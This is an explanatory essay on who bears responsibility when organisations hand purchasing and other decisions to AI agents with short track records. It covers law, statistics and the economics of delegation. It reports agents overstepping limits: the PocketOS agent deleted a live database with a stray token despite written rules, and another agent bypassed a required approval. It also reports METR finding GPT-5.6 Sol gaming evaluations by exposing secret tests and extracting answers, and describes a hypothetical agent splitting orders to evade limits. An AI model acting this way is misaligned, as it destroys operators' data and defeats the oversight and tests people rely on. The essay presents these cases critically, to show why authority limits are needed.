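# Who is responsible when an organisation gives decisions to an AI system with a short track record

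## What it means to hand decisions to an AI system with a short record

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment account. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, but they take actions themselves instead of only producing text for a person to act on. Companies now use agents to write code, deal with customers and buy goods. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems in real businesses, opened a shop as an experiment and gave its agent control of hiring, stocking, ordering and design.

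Most of these AI systems have not been observed for long. An organisation that relies on one still has to settle who decides what the system may do and who pays when it causes loss. The system cannot pay, because it is not a person in law and owns nothing. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

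A wholesaler might let an AI agent place purchase orders with its suppliers, up to a set value and with a member of staff approving each order before it goes out. Suppose that in eight weeks the agent has placed 300 orders with no serious error, meaning one that loses the order's full value, and management now wants to raise the limit and remove the human approval. Management can use statistics to judge how much this record proves about the next 300 orders, but who may act on that evidence, and who bears the risk, depends on four things that people often confuse with one another.

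### Control, authority, responsibility and liability

Control is the practical power to steer or stop the system. The wholesaler has some control because it writes the agent's instructions, connects the accounts and can switch the agent off. But control can also exist only on paper. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, lawyer Matthias Artzt and AI researcher John deVadoss argue that human oversight is meaningful only when the person in charge has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. An employee who sees only a supplier's name and a total can refuse any order but lacks the information to judge which ones to refuse.

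Authority is what the system may do. An authority limit is a bound on what it may decide without a person's approval, and an organisation can set the limit by value, by kind of action or by whether someone can reverse the action. What a system's instructions permit often differs from what its access allows. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example from a member of its working group of lawyers. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, and the rules required the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, but the agent's access still let it use a workaround to put the change into the live system without his approval.

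Responsibility is the duty to see that things go well, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. At the wholesaler, the purchasing manager has this duty, and so do the directors above the manager. Artzt and deVadoss want the law to impose duties on an organisation because it chose to let an agent act without prior human review.

Liability, the legal obligation to pay for a loss, can fall on a party with very little control. IMDA's working group worried that each company in the supply chain would use its contract to disclaim responsibility for unexpected behaviour, leaving the customer at the end with the whole risk. A wholesaler that signed such terms could bear the cost of a flaw in a model it can neither inspect nor change.

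Management's plan gives the agent more authority and the wholesaler less control, but it does not transfer responsibility or liability to anyone else.

### The parties

The developer trains the underlying AI model. The system provider builds an agent or product on top of that model, and the deployer gives the agent authority and uses it for its own purposes. In the example, the wholesaler is the deployer. It probably bought its purchasing agent from a system provider and may never have dealt with the developer. An outsider is a person harmed by the system who has no contract with any party that built or used it, such as a stranger whose personal data the agent exposed. The wholesaler's suppliers are not outsiders, because they have contracts with the wholesaler.

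Real chains are longer. IMDA also counts the companies that supply the agent's tools, the platforms on which people build agents, and individual users, and it notes that one organisation can hold several of these roles. According to the Business Times' article, each party "controls a slice, none controls all of it." A party's position in the chain affects what it knows and what it can control. Developers shape the model's basic behaviour but see little of what anyone later does with it. Deployers know the task and its dangers but have few ways to change how the model behaves.

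Contracts can divide the risk among the parties that sign them, but general law has to determine who is responsible when an outsider is harmed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 shows these roles and distinctions in practice. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's entire live database. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model developed by Anthropic.

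Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* follows the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found an API token, which works as a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command took about nine seconds to wipe the storage that held both the live data and the backups.

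Leib reports that Crane described 30 hours of disruption and the loss of three months of reservations. When customers arrived to collect cars, some rental firms could not find their bookings. PocketOS began to rebuild its records from payment data, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data from its off-site disaster backups, 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane got in touch.

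According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. However, the token gave the agent access to everything in the company's Railway account. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make clear which one to choose.

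Railway had most of the control over the outcome when the agent deleted the storage, though it had neither built nor deployed the agent. People who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, which would have made this deletion a minor problem.

Responsibility was in dispute from the start. Crane blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane said he had contacted lawyers, though the recovery presumably left much less to claim. The rental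 customers at the counter had contracts with the rental firms but none with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

Nearly all of the detail comes from Crane and Railway, and each had an interest in how the incident was described. The agent's own explanation is even less reliable. Crane asked it what had happened and published its reply, an apology with a list of broken rules. Live Science points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, so the reply is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

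### The legal terms

Several bodies of law determine who pays, and the details vary by country. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. According to IMDA's summary of the common law, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a loss that was not too remote. If the wholesaler's agent harmed somebody after management removed the approval step, a court might ask whether a reasonable business would have removed it after eight weeks.

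Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. One old source of the idea is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English decision about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. Many countries apply a similar rule to manufacturers of defective products.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. An employer is liable for its delivery driver's careless driving even if it chose and trained the driver well. If a human buyer at the wholesaler committed a wrong in the course of the job, the wholesaler would be liable in the same way. The rule does not automatically apply to software, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense.

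Under limited liability, if a company becomes insolvent (cannot pay its debts), its owners lose only what they invested. This lets people invest in risky businesses, but it also means that someone with an excellent claim against a small system provider may recover nothing. In formal insolvency proceedings, an office-holder (a trustee, administrator or liquidator) usually takes charge, gathers what the company still owns and shares it among the creditors in an order set by law. A person harmed by the company's AI system would be one of those creditors, along with others such as the bank and the landlord.

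Directors, who run the company, have a duty of care to manage it with the skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone in their position. They generally owe this duty to the company, so it is usually the company, or an office-holder acting for it, that can claim from a careless director. At the wholesaler, the duty applies to the directors who agree to remove the approval step, and it covers what they asked to see before they agreed.

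### Why the records are short

A track record is a system's observed successes and failures on a given kind of task. Developers replace systems too often for any of them to build a long one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* dates that model's release to 9 June 2026 and already labels it "legacy". Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, making three versions in five months. Competitors release models at the same pace. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day span that month.

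A deployer that rents its model can put off moving to a new release, but not indefinitely, because the provider can withdraw the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 went on sale on 24 November 2025 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would withdraw the model from its programming interface on 22 January 2027. That date is just under fourteen months after the model went on sale and sixty days after the notice. If the wholesaler's agent ran on Opus 4.5, the wholesaler would have about as long to test the replacement as it has spent collecting its 300 orders.

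Other developers retire models on different timetables. OpenAI gave six months' notice before shutting down GPT-5 in its programming interface on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds that versions customers had adapted with their own data stop working the same day. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it will generally retire models "two generations back" in its consumer product, ChatGPT.

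Google's method of retiring models is the most awkward for anyone keeping a record. From 1 December 2026, it automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The deployer's software keeps running, but the answers change, so a company that missed the notice could unknowingly add the new model's results to the old model's record.

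A deployer can run an openly available model on its own servers, where no developer can retire it. But it then gives up the improvements that made it want an agent in the first place, or at least gets them later than its competitors. Few managers keen to automate purchasing will find that attractive.

Even a model that never changed would be only one part of the agent, which also includes its instructions, its tools, the data it reads and the permissions it holds. The developer will not have tested that combination. Artzt and deVadoss argue that harm usually comes from the way the parts interact, for instance when a system with excessive authority acts on poor data, and rarely from one defective part. A new supplier catalogue or a reworded instruction can therefore make the earlier record a less reliable guide, even though the product still has the same name.

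The same goes for the wholesaler's approval step. For eight weeks an employee has looked at every order before it went out, so the 300 clean orders are the work of both the agent and that employee. The agent has no track record yet of ordering alone and in larger amounts.

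## What a short record shows about reliability

The wholesaler's agent has placed 300 orders without a serious error. An agent that makes a serious error once in every 500 orders on average would have about a 55% chance of doing the same. A clean record can therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

### The 3/n bound

Let p be the chance of a serious error on any one order. Suppose for now that the orders are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The chance that one order goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n orders in a row go well is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%. They find the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening, and they reject every higher value as implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and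 solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation is slightly too high for very short records. For ten clean orders, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

So the wholesaler can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate is still possible, and would mean losing the full value of about three of its next 300 orders. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 orders without a serious error. That would take 80 weeks at its present pace, but Anthropic will withdraw Claude Opus 4.5 about 61 weeks after its release. A single serious error would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of orders, so the wholesaler would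 then need about 4,700 orders.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied this argument to safety-critical software, such as flight controls that should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers in the United States do. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

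Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a car is safe, if its design gives strong grounds to expect safety. They also warned that careless attempts at caution can produce estimates that are too optimistic.

### What the manager believed beforehand

The 3/n bound leaves out what the manager knew before the first order. Bayesian statistics lets the manager include that knowledge as a prior, a belief about the failure rate that is updated as results arrive. When each order either succeeds or fails, the usual prior is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of imaginary past failures and successes, respectively. After f real failures and s real successes, the parameters become a + f and b + s, and the expected failure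 rate is (a + f) / (a + b + f + s).

Three managers might watch the same agent with different expectations. One has no opinion and starts with one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. A sceptic expects one order in ten to fail and is as sure of this as if she had seen 100 orders. A confident manager expects one order in 1,000 to fail and is as sure of this as if he had seen 1,000 orders.

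| Manager | Expected failure rate at the start | After 10 clean orders | After 300 | After 3,000 | Chance, after 300, that the next 300 are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion (1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.33% | 0.03% | 50% |
| Sceptic (10, 90) | 10% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 0.32% | under 1% |
| Confident (1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.025% | 81% |

Ten clean orders barely change the sceptic's estimate or the confident manager's. Even after 300, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, though both people did the arithmetic correctly. The 50% in the top row matches Littlewood and Strigini's result for software. They found that, without any prior knowledge, a period of running without failure gives only about an even chance of another such period of the same length.

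The managers are therefore arguing mostly about their priors. The confident manager's prior was equivalent to evidence from 1,000 orders before the agent had placed any, and he should be able to point to evidence that justifies it. The system provider's own trials might count, as might another wholesaler's results with the same agent. A good sales demonstration should not count for much.

Few managers do this sum on paper. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how closely people follow it in their heads. They asked 240 American adults to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, with an AI assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

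In every round, participants either answered alone or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, they said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used those replies to work out how firmly each person held the starting belief, and therefore how much it should have changed under Bayes' rule.

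People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rule required. The proportion stayed between 47% and 52% when the researchers changed how they treated unusable replies.

Participants' beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant finished one task with an estimate ten points higher, their starting estimate for the next was three or four points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues count any such carryover as an error. That seems a little strict, since the assistant was the same throughout and participants could reasonably have treated its skill on one task as some guide to the next. But carryover could still mislead a deployer, for example if a manager starts out trusting the agent's purchasing only because it writes good emails.

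Part of the prior reflected participants' general trust in automation rather than anything about the AI itself. Before seeing any answers, participants were about eight points more optimistic for each extra point on a five-point scale of that trust.

Other research suggests that people overreact to errors. Biswas and colleagues cite work on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible mistakes put people off an algorithm that was better than the alternative. They also cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The difference may be due to the low stakes in the scripted experiment, where the largest bonus was £3 and nobody had to answer to a superior for a mistake.

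### Where the assumptions fail

The bound and the Beta calculations both assume that the 300 orders are independent, that the process producing them stays the same, and that every failure counts equally. AI agents violate all three assumptions.

A model's results are not independent, because it tends to succeed or fail on the same things every time. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gives each model six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

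Suppose the wholesaler's 300 orders were for 30 products, each ordered ten times, and the agent handles a given product the same way every time. Then the record holds 30 trials, not 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. The correct bound is probably between these two figures.

Adding other companies' records helps less than it appears to, because every copy of an agent shares the same flaws. If 50 wholesalers ran the same agent and each had 300 clean orders, the combined 15,000 would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.02%. But if a popular supplier changed its invoice format in a way the model misreads, all 50 could fail in the same week. This is also a problem for any insurer that pools their records.

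Conditions also change, and management's plan to raise the limit and drop the approval step is a large change. The most useful evidence in the wholesaler's files may be the list of orders that the employee refused or corrected. If the agent proposed 306 orders and the employee stopped six with serious errors, the agent's own failure rate was about 2%, with an upper bound just under 4%. A clean record also means only that nobody has found an error yet. An overpayment made in week seven might go unnoticed until the audit.

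A count of failures also leaves out how much each one costs. Suppose the agent accepts a forged change to a supplier's bank details once in every 2,000 orders, and the company loses £200,000 each time before anyone notices. The average loss is £100 per order, yet there is an 86% chance that no such failure would occur in 300 orders. PocketOS's agent might have finished many ordinary coding jobs before the one in which it found the token. To turn a failure bound into a spending limit, management has to estimate the loss from each kind of failure, including kinds that have not happened yet.

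People also tend to hand over the easy work first. The wholesaler's agent probably began with repeat orders from familiar suppliers. If it never failed on those but made a serious error on one in 20 orders from new suppliers, it would fail on one order in 200 once new suppliers made up a tenth of its work. The first 300 orders would not have revealed this. Published tests have a similar bias. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that agents did worse on messier ones.

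Finally, a system may behave differently during testing. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task it hid code in its draft answers to reveal what secret tests were checking. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

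These were software tests with an automatic scorer, and buying stock is different. But the agent's instructions may well mention that an employee checks each order. If so, removing the check changes the model's instructions as well as who catches its mistakes.

### How the yardstick changes the answer

A deployer with a short record of its own will look for published tests to supplement it, and METR's time horizon is among the best known. METR pays human experts to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts those chances of success. Neither figure describes how long an agent can work unattended, though people often read them that way.

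A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's figures for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Neither rate is good enough for a wholesaler, who would lose three orders in every 300 even at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Under the 3/n rule, proving 99% success on just one kind of task takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

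How testers score cheating can matter even more. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) under its usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

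OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

The wholesaler faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent had split ten large purchases in two to keep each half under the authority limit, and all the goods had arrived with no money lost. Under management's current definition of failure, the record would still be perfect. If evading the limit counts as a failure, the failure rate is above 3%, and I think that is the rate that matters when deciding whether to raise the limit.

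The time a person needs for each task is uncertain as well. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Placing a purchase order probably takes a clerk a few minutes, so if the same pattern holds outside software, that time is a poor guide to whether the agent will get the order right.

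Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A buyer needs to know which set-up is closer to the product on offer.

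METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Purchasing involves both kinds of work. Software can check whether the agent ordered the right part at the agreed price, but it cannot so easily check whether a new supplier is sound.

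The gap appears to be wider in real workplaces. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

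Some of that gap comes from how the two sides measure a task. METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as shorter inside a company. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Research at an AI company is harder than ordering stock, so his figures in minutes do not apply to the wholesaler. His comparison is still a good reason to trust a modest record of the actual job over an impressive score on a different one.

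### What a new version inherits

When the provider replaces the model, the wholesaler has to decide how much of the 300-order record still counts. A simple method is to give the old orders less weight. If management thinks each should count a tenth as much as a new one, the 300 clean orders count as 30, and the upper bound goes back up to 9.5%. After 60 clean orders from the new version, the effective total is 90 and the bound falls to 3.3%.

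The discount obscures the possibility that a new version behaves like the old one in most respects and much worse in one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new model is as good as the old one, with an expected failure rate of 0.33%, and a 10% chance that a new flaw makes it fail on 5% of orders. Its expected failure rate is then about 0.8%. Even if the old model had placed a million orders without a failure, the new model's expected rate would still be about 0.5%, because the remaining risk comes from the possible new flaw.

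Behaviour can change a great deal between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the scope it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so 0% of the time. Anyone using Sol's record to predict Astra's behaviour on this test would have greatly overestimated how often it would exceed its scope.

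The zero result is also limited evidence, because OpenAI designed the test and reported the result on its own product. The 3/n rule applies here as it does to purchase orders, so 100 clean cases would leave a rate of 3% possible. In June, before Astra's release, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection. An outside tester would need access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had fewer of these tendencies or had become better at hiding them.

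A deployer can get better evidence by running both versions side by side. The wholesaler could give the new model the same 300 requests, without letting it place any orders, and compare its choices with the old model's. If the two agree on 297, staff need to examine only the other three, and they learn in a few days where the versions differ. But the comparison covers only situations that have already come up, and it cannot show how suppliers would respond to the new model's orders. Deciding whether to count the old model's successes in the new model's statistics also does not settle whether the old model's failures count against the new one in law.

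## Setting limits on what the system may decide

Companies faced choices like the wholesaler's long before AI, whenever they had to decide how much to leave to employees who knew more than their managers and had slightly different goals.

### The economics of delegation

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic theory of delegation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In his model, a manager cannot use bonuses to steer a subordinate and can only limit which decisions the subordinate may make alone. The manager should allow a wide range of decisions when the subordinate knows more and wants nearly the same things, and a narrow range otherwise.

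A standard version of the model shows why a cap can work better than full trust or none. Suppose the right order is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 cases, and only the buyer knows the number. The cost of a wrong order grows with the square of the error. The buyer likes full shelves and orders ten cases too many if left alone.

If the wholesaler fixes every order at 50 cases, the average squared error is about 833. Giving the buyer full discretion cuts it to 100. Letting the buyer order anything up to 90 cases cuts it to about 87, the lowest possible. When the buyer hits that cap, the right number lies between 80 and 100, so 90 is the best guess. The ideal cap is 100 minus the buyer's bias, and once the bias reaches 50, the wholesaler should give the buyer no discretion.

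In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, so a system that chooses which options a manager sees can acquire it even if the manager still signs off on the decision.

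Park also describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates to an AI system whose limits come from its vendor. The organisation can change the instructions but not the values that the vendor trained into the model. Park gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 20 business decisions with two options each, and tested Meta's model both before and after that training. The training made Meta's model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it good reason to, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the evidence on the commercial models is indirect because nobody outside the vendor can compare their earlier versions. A deployer can still run a similar test by asking the system to make the same purchasing decision twice, first prioritising low cost and then reliability, and checking whether its choice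 changes.

### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

Holmström's manager knows the buyer's bias, but nobody knows an AI system's bias precisely. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of whether to delegate under that uncertainty. It considers the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the alignment of its aims with the user's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it.

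To hand over every possible decision to an AI agent, a user needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. If she learned that the agent expected a deal to earn at least €1,000, she would have to expect at least €1,000 herself, and the same would have to hold for every deal and every sum. The agent's aims would also have to match hers almost perfectly. The proof assumes that the agent has consistent beliefs and preferences. Real AI models may lack these, and the researchers expect the problem to be harder for such models.

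The conditions are much looser for one kind of decision. In one example, a box holds a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, all equally likely. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it shut and earns nothing. Before Bob decides, he learns one amount that is not in the box. But he gives large sums less weight than Alice does, treating a $400 loss as four times as important as a $25 gain, while she treats it as sixteen times as important.

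So Bob sometimes opens the box when Alice, with the same information, would not. His choices still earn her about $23 a box on average. He would earn her about $29 if he shared her view of money, so his misalignment costs her about $6 a box, much less than his information is worth.

Herrmann and colleagues then suppose that Alice pays Bob $50, and conclude that she should still delegate. Their scoring is misleading because it gives Bob credit for the fee whenever he leaves the box shut. In dollars, his help is worth less than the $50 fee, even if she pays only when he opens the box.

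In another example, Alice and Bob think identically, but Bob can also open two boxes that contain only gains, so he averages 1.90 a box and she averages 0.67. Extra reach can also make an agent much worse to use if the extra options are bad, as with the stray token at PocketOS. Developers and system providers largely determine an agent's accuracy and alignment, but the deployer can independently reduce its reach by setting an authority limit.

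Simulations by Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user can learn by trial and error when to delegate. The researchers warn that this works less well as the stakes rise, because mistakes made while learning do more harm.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a quantity that an organisation adjusts continuously. The organisation keeps an independently validated way of making the decision and blends its answer with the AI's:

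decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation

The weight on the agent's recommendation, α, runs from 0 to 1. If the wholesaler's agent recommends 500 cases, the old reorder formula gives 300 and α is 0.25, the wholesaler orders 350.

To set α, the organisation first estimates which situation it is in, such as normal demand or a slump, and keeps updating the estimate by Bayes' rule. Next, it calculates a risk score from how uncertain the estimate is, how sharply it has just changed and the average loss it implies. Finally, it chooses the α with the best long-run value after penalties for risk, departing from the validated recommendation and the cost of review.

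Suppose a slump would cost the wholesaler €10,000 and normal demand would cost nothing. If the estimated probability of a slump stays at 10%, the risk score is about 470. If odd sales figures raise that probability to 50% in one week, the score rises to about 7,550, and the agent's authority should fall before anyone has lost money. Dixon multiplies the quantities together, so the score is zero when the organisation is certain that a slump is coming. The other penalties have to cover that case.

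In the model, the AI's stated confidence carries no weight unless something else changes with it, so an agent should not get more authority just because it reports 99% confidence.

Dixon proves that the AI's authority falls as the risk score rises and grows as evidence improves, but the proofs assume much of the result. For example, the proof about evidence assumes that better evidence makes higher authority more valuable. Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets. Dixon's policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or reliably good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulled decisions straight back towards the validated recommendation did best. The comparison favoured Dixon's policy because it used the objective that the policy is designed to maximise.

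The simulations were about investment, where a fund can easily act on a quarter of a recommendation. A wholesaler would learn little from sending a suspicious supplier a quarter of a payment. For all-or-nothing decisions, the wholesaler can instead vary which orders the agent may place alone.

### A limit on order value

Let p be the upper bound on the failure rate, which the 3/n rule gives for a clean record. If a serious error loses an order's full value V, the expected loss on that order is at most p × V. If management will accept an expected loss of c per order, it should set:

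V ≤ c / p

With c = €20 and 300 clean orders, p is 1% and the limit is €2,000.

| Record | Upper bound on failure rate | Order limit at c = €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean orders | 26% | €77 |
| 300 clean orders | 1% | €2,000 |
| 300 orders, one serious error | about 1.6% | about €1,270 |
| 3,000 clean orders | 0.1% | €20,000 |
| 300 clean orders on an old model, each counted as a tenth | 9.5% | €210 |

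The choice of c is a business decision, but c should not exceed what the agent saves on each order. If the agent saves the wholesaler €15 per order in staff time and better prices, accepting an expected loss of €20 per order makes no sense.

The limits in the table are cautious because they use the highest plausible failure rate. After 300 clean orders, the manager with no prior opinion would set a limit of about €6,000, the sceptic €800 and the confident manager €26,000 if they used the expected rate instead. Management should choose the method before anyone calculates which one gives the most convenient limit.

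The formula also leaves out total exposure. The agent places about 38 orders a week, so if errors take four weeks to surface, it could commit about €300,000 at the €2,000 limit, or €3 million at the €20,000 limit, before anyone noticed a problem. The wholesaler needs a separate cap on the total value of orders that nobody has yet checked against goods received.

Failures may also happen at the same time. Three separate failures in 300 orders at the limit would cost €6,000. A 1% chance that all 300 fail in the same eight weeks has the same expected cost, but if that happened the company would lose €600,000. A loss that size might bankrupt a company that could easily budget for the separate failures.

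Finally, c covers only the wholesaler's own losses. An unsafe component bought for €50 could injure a stranger, and an order form with the wrong attachment could expose customers' addresses. An order's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do to outsiders, so the wholesaler has to limit that harm with rules about what the agent may buy and which data it may read.

### Other kinds of limit

A value limit works best with a limit on the number of decisions or the period they cover. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf, one agent wrote that its user had allowed it to buy a single item for under $5. That user could not lose more than $5. A limit of $5 per purchase, with no limit on the number of purchases, would not have capped the total loss.

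Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a San Francisco shop to run and limited its total budget. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the only conditions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent comes to $270,000 over the full term, so the agent's budget covered only part of the money the company had put at risk.

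Limits on the kinds of action an agent may take work best as a list of what is allowed, because nobody can foresee everything that should be forbidden. The wholesaler might allow repeat orders from approved suppliers and require approval for a new supplier, changed bank details or a contract longer than a month. Similarly, when managers stay in charge of a bankrupt company, insolvency law lets them conduct ordinary business without approval, but not unusual transactions.

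Whether someone can reverse an action may matter more than how much it costs, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The wholesaler could let the agent place large orders that the wholesaler can cancel within a day, but require approval for even small payments made in advance.

The wholesaler can set time limits, such as a date on which the agent's authority expires unless someone renews it. That date should be no later than the day the model is withdrawn. The wholesaler can also let the agent place orders only while someone is at work to stop it, and cap the number of orders per hour.

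The cap on unchecked orders should cover all copies of an agent together, because software is easy to copy. If the wholesaler runs ten copies with a €2,000 limit each, the copies can commit €20,000 at once, and they will tend to make the same mistake.

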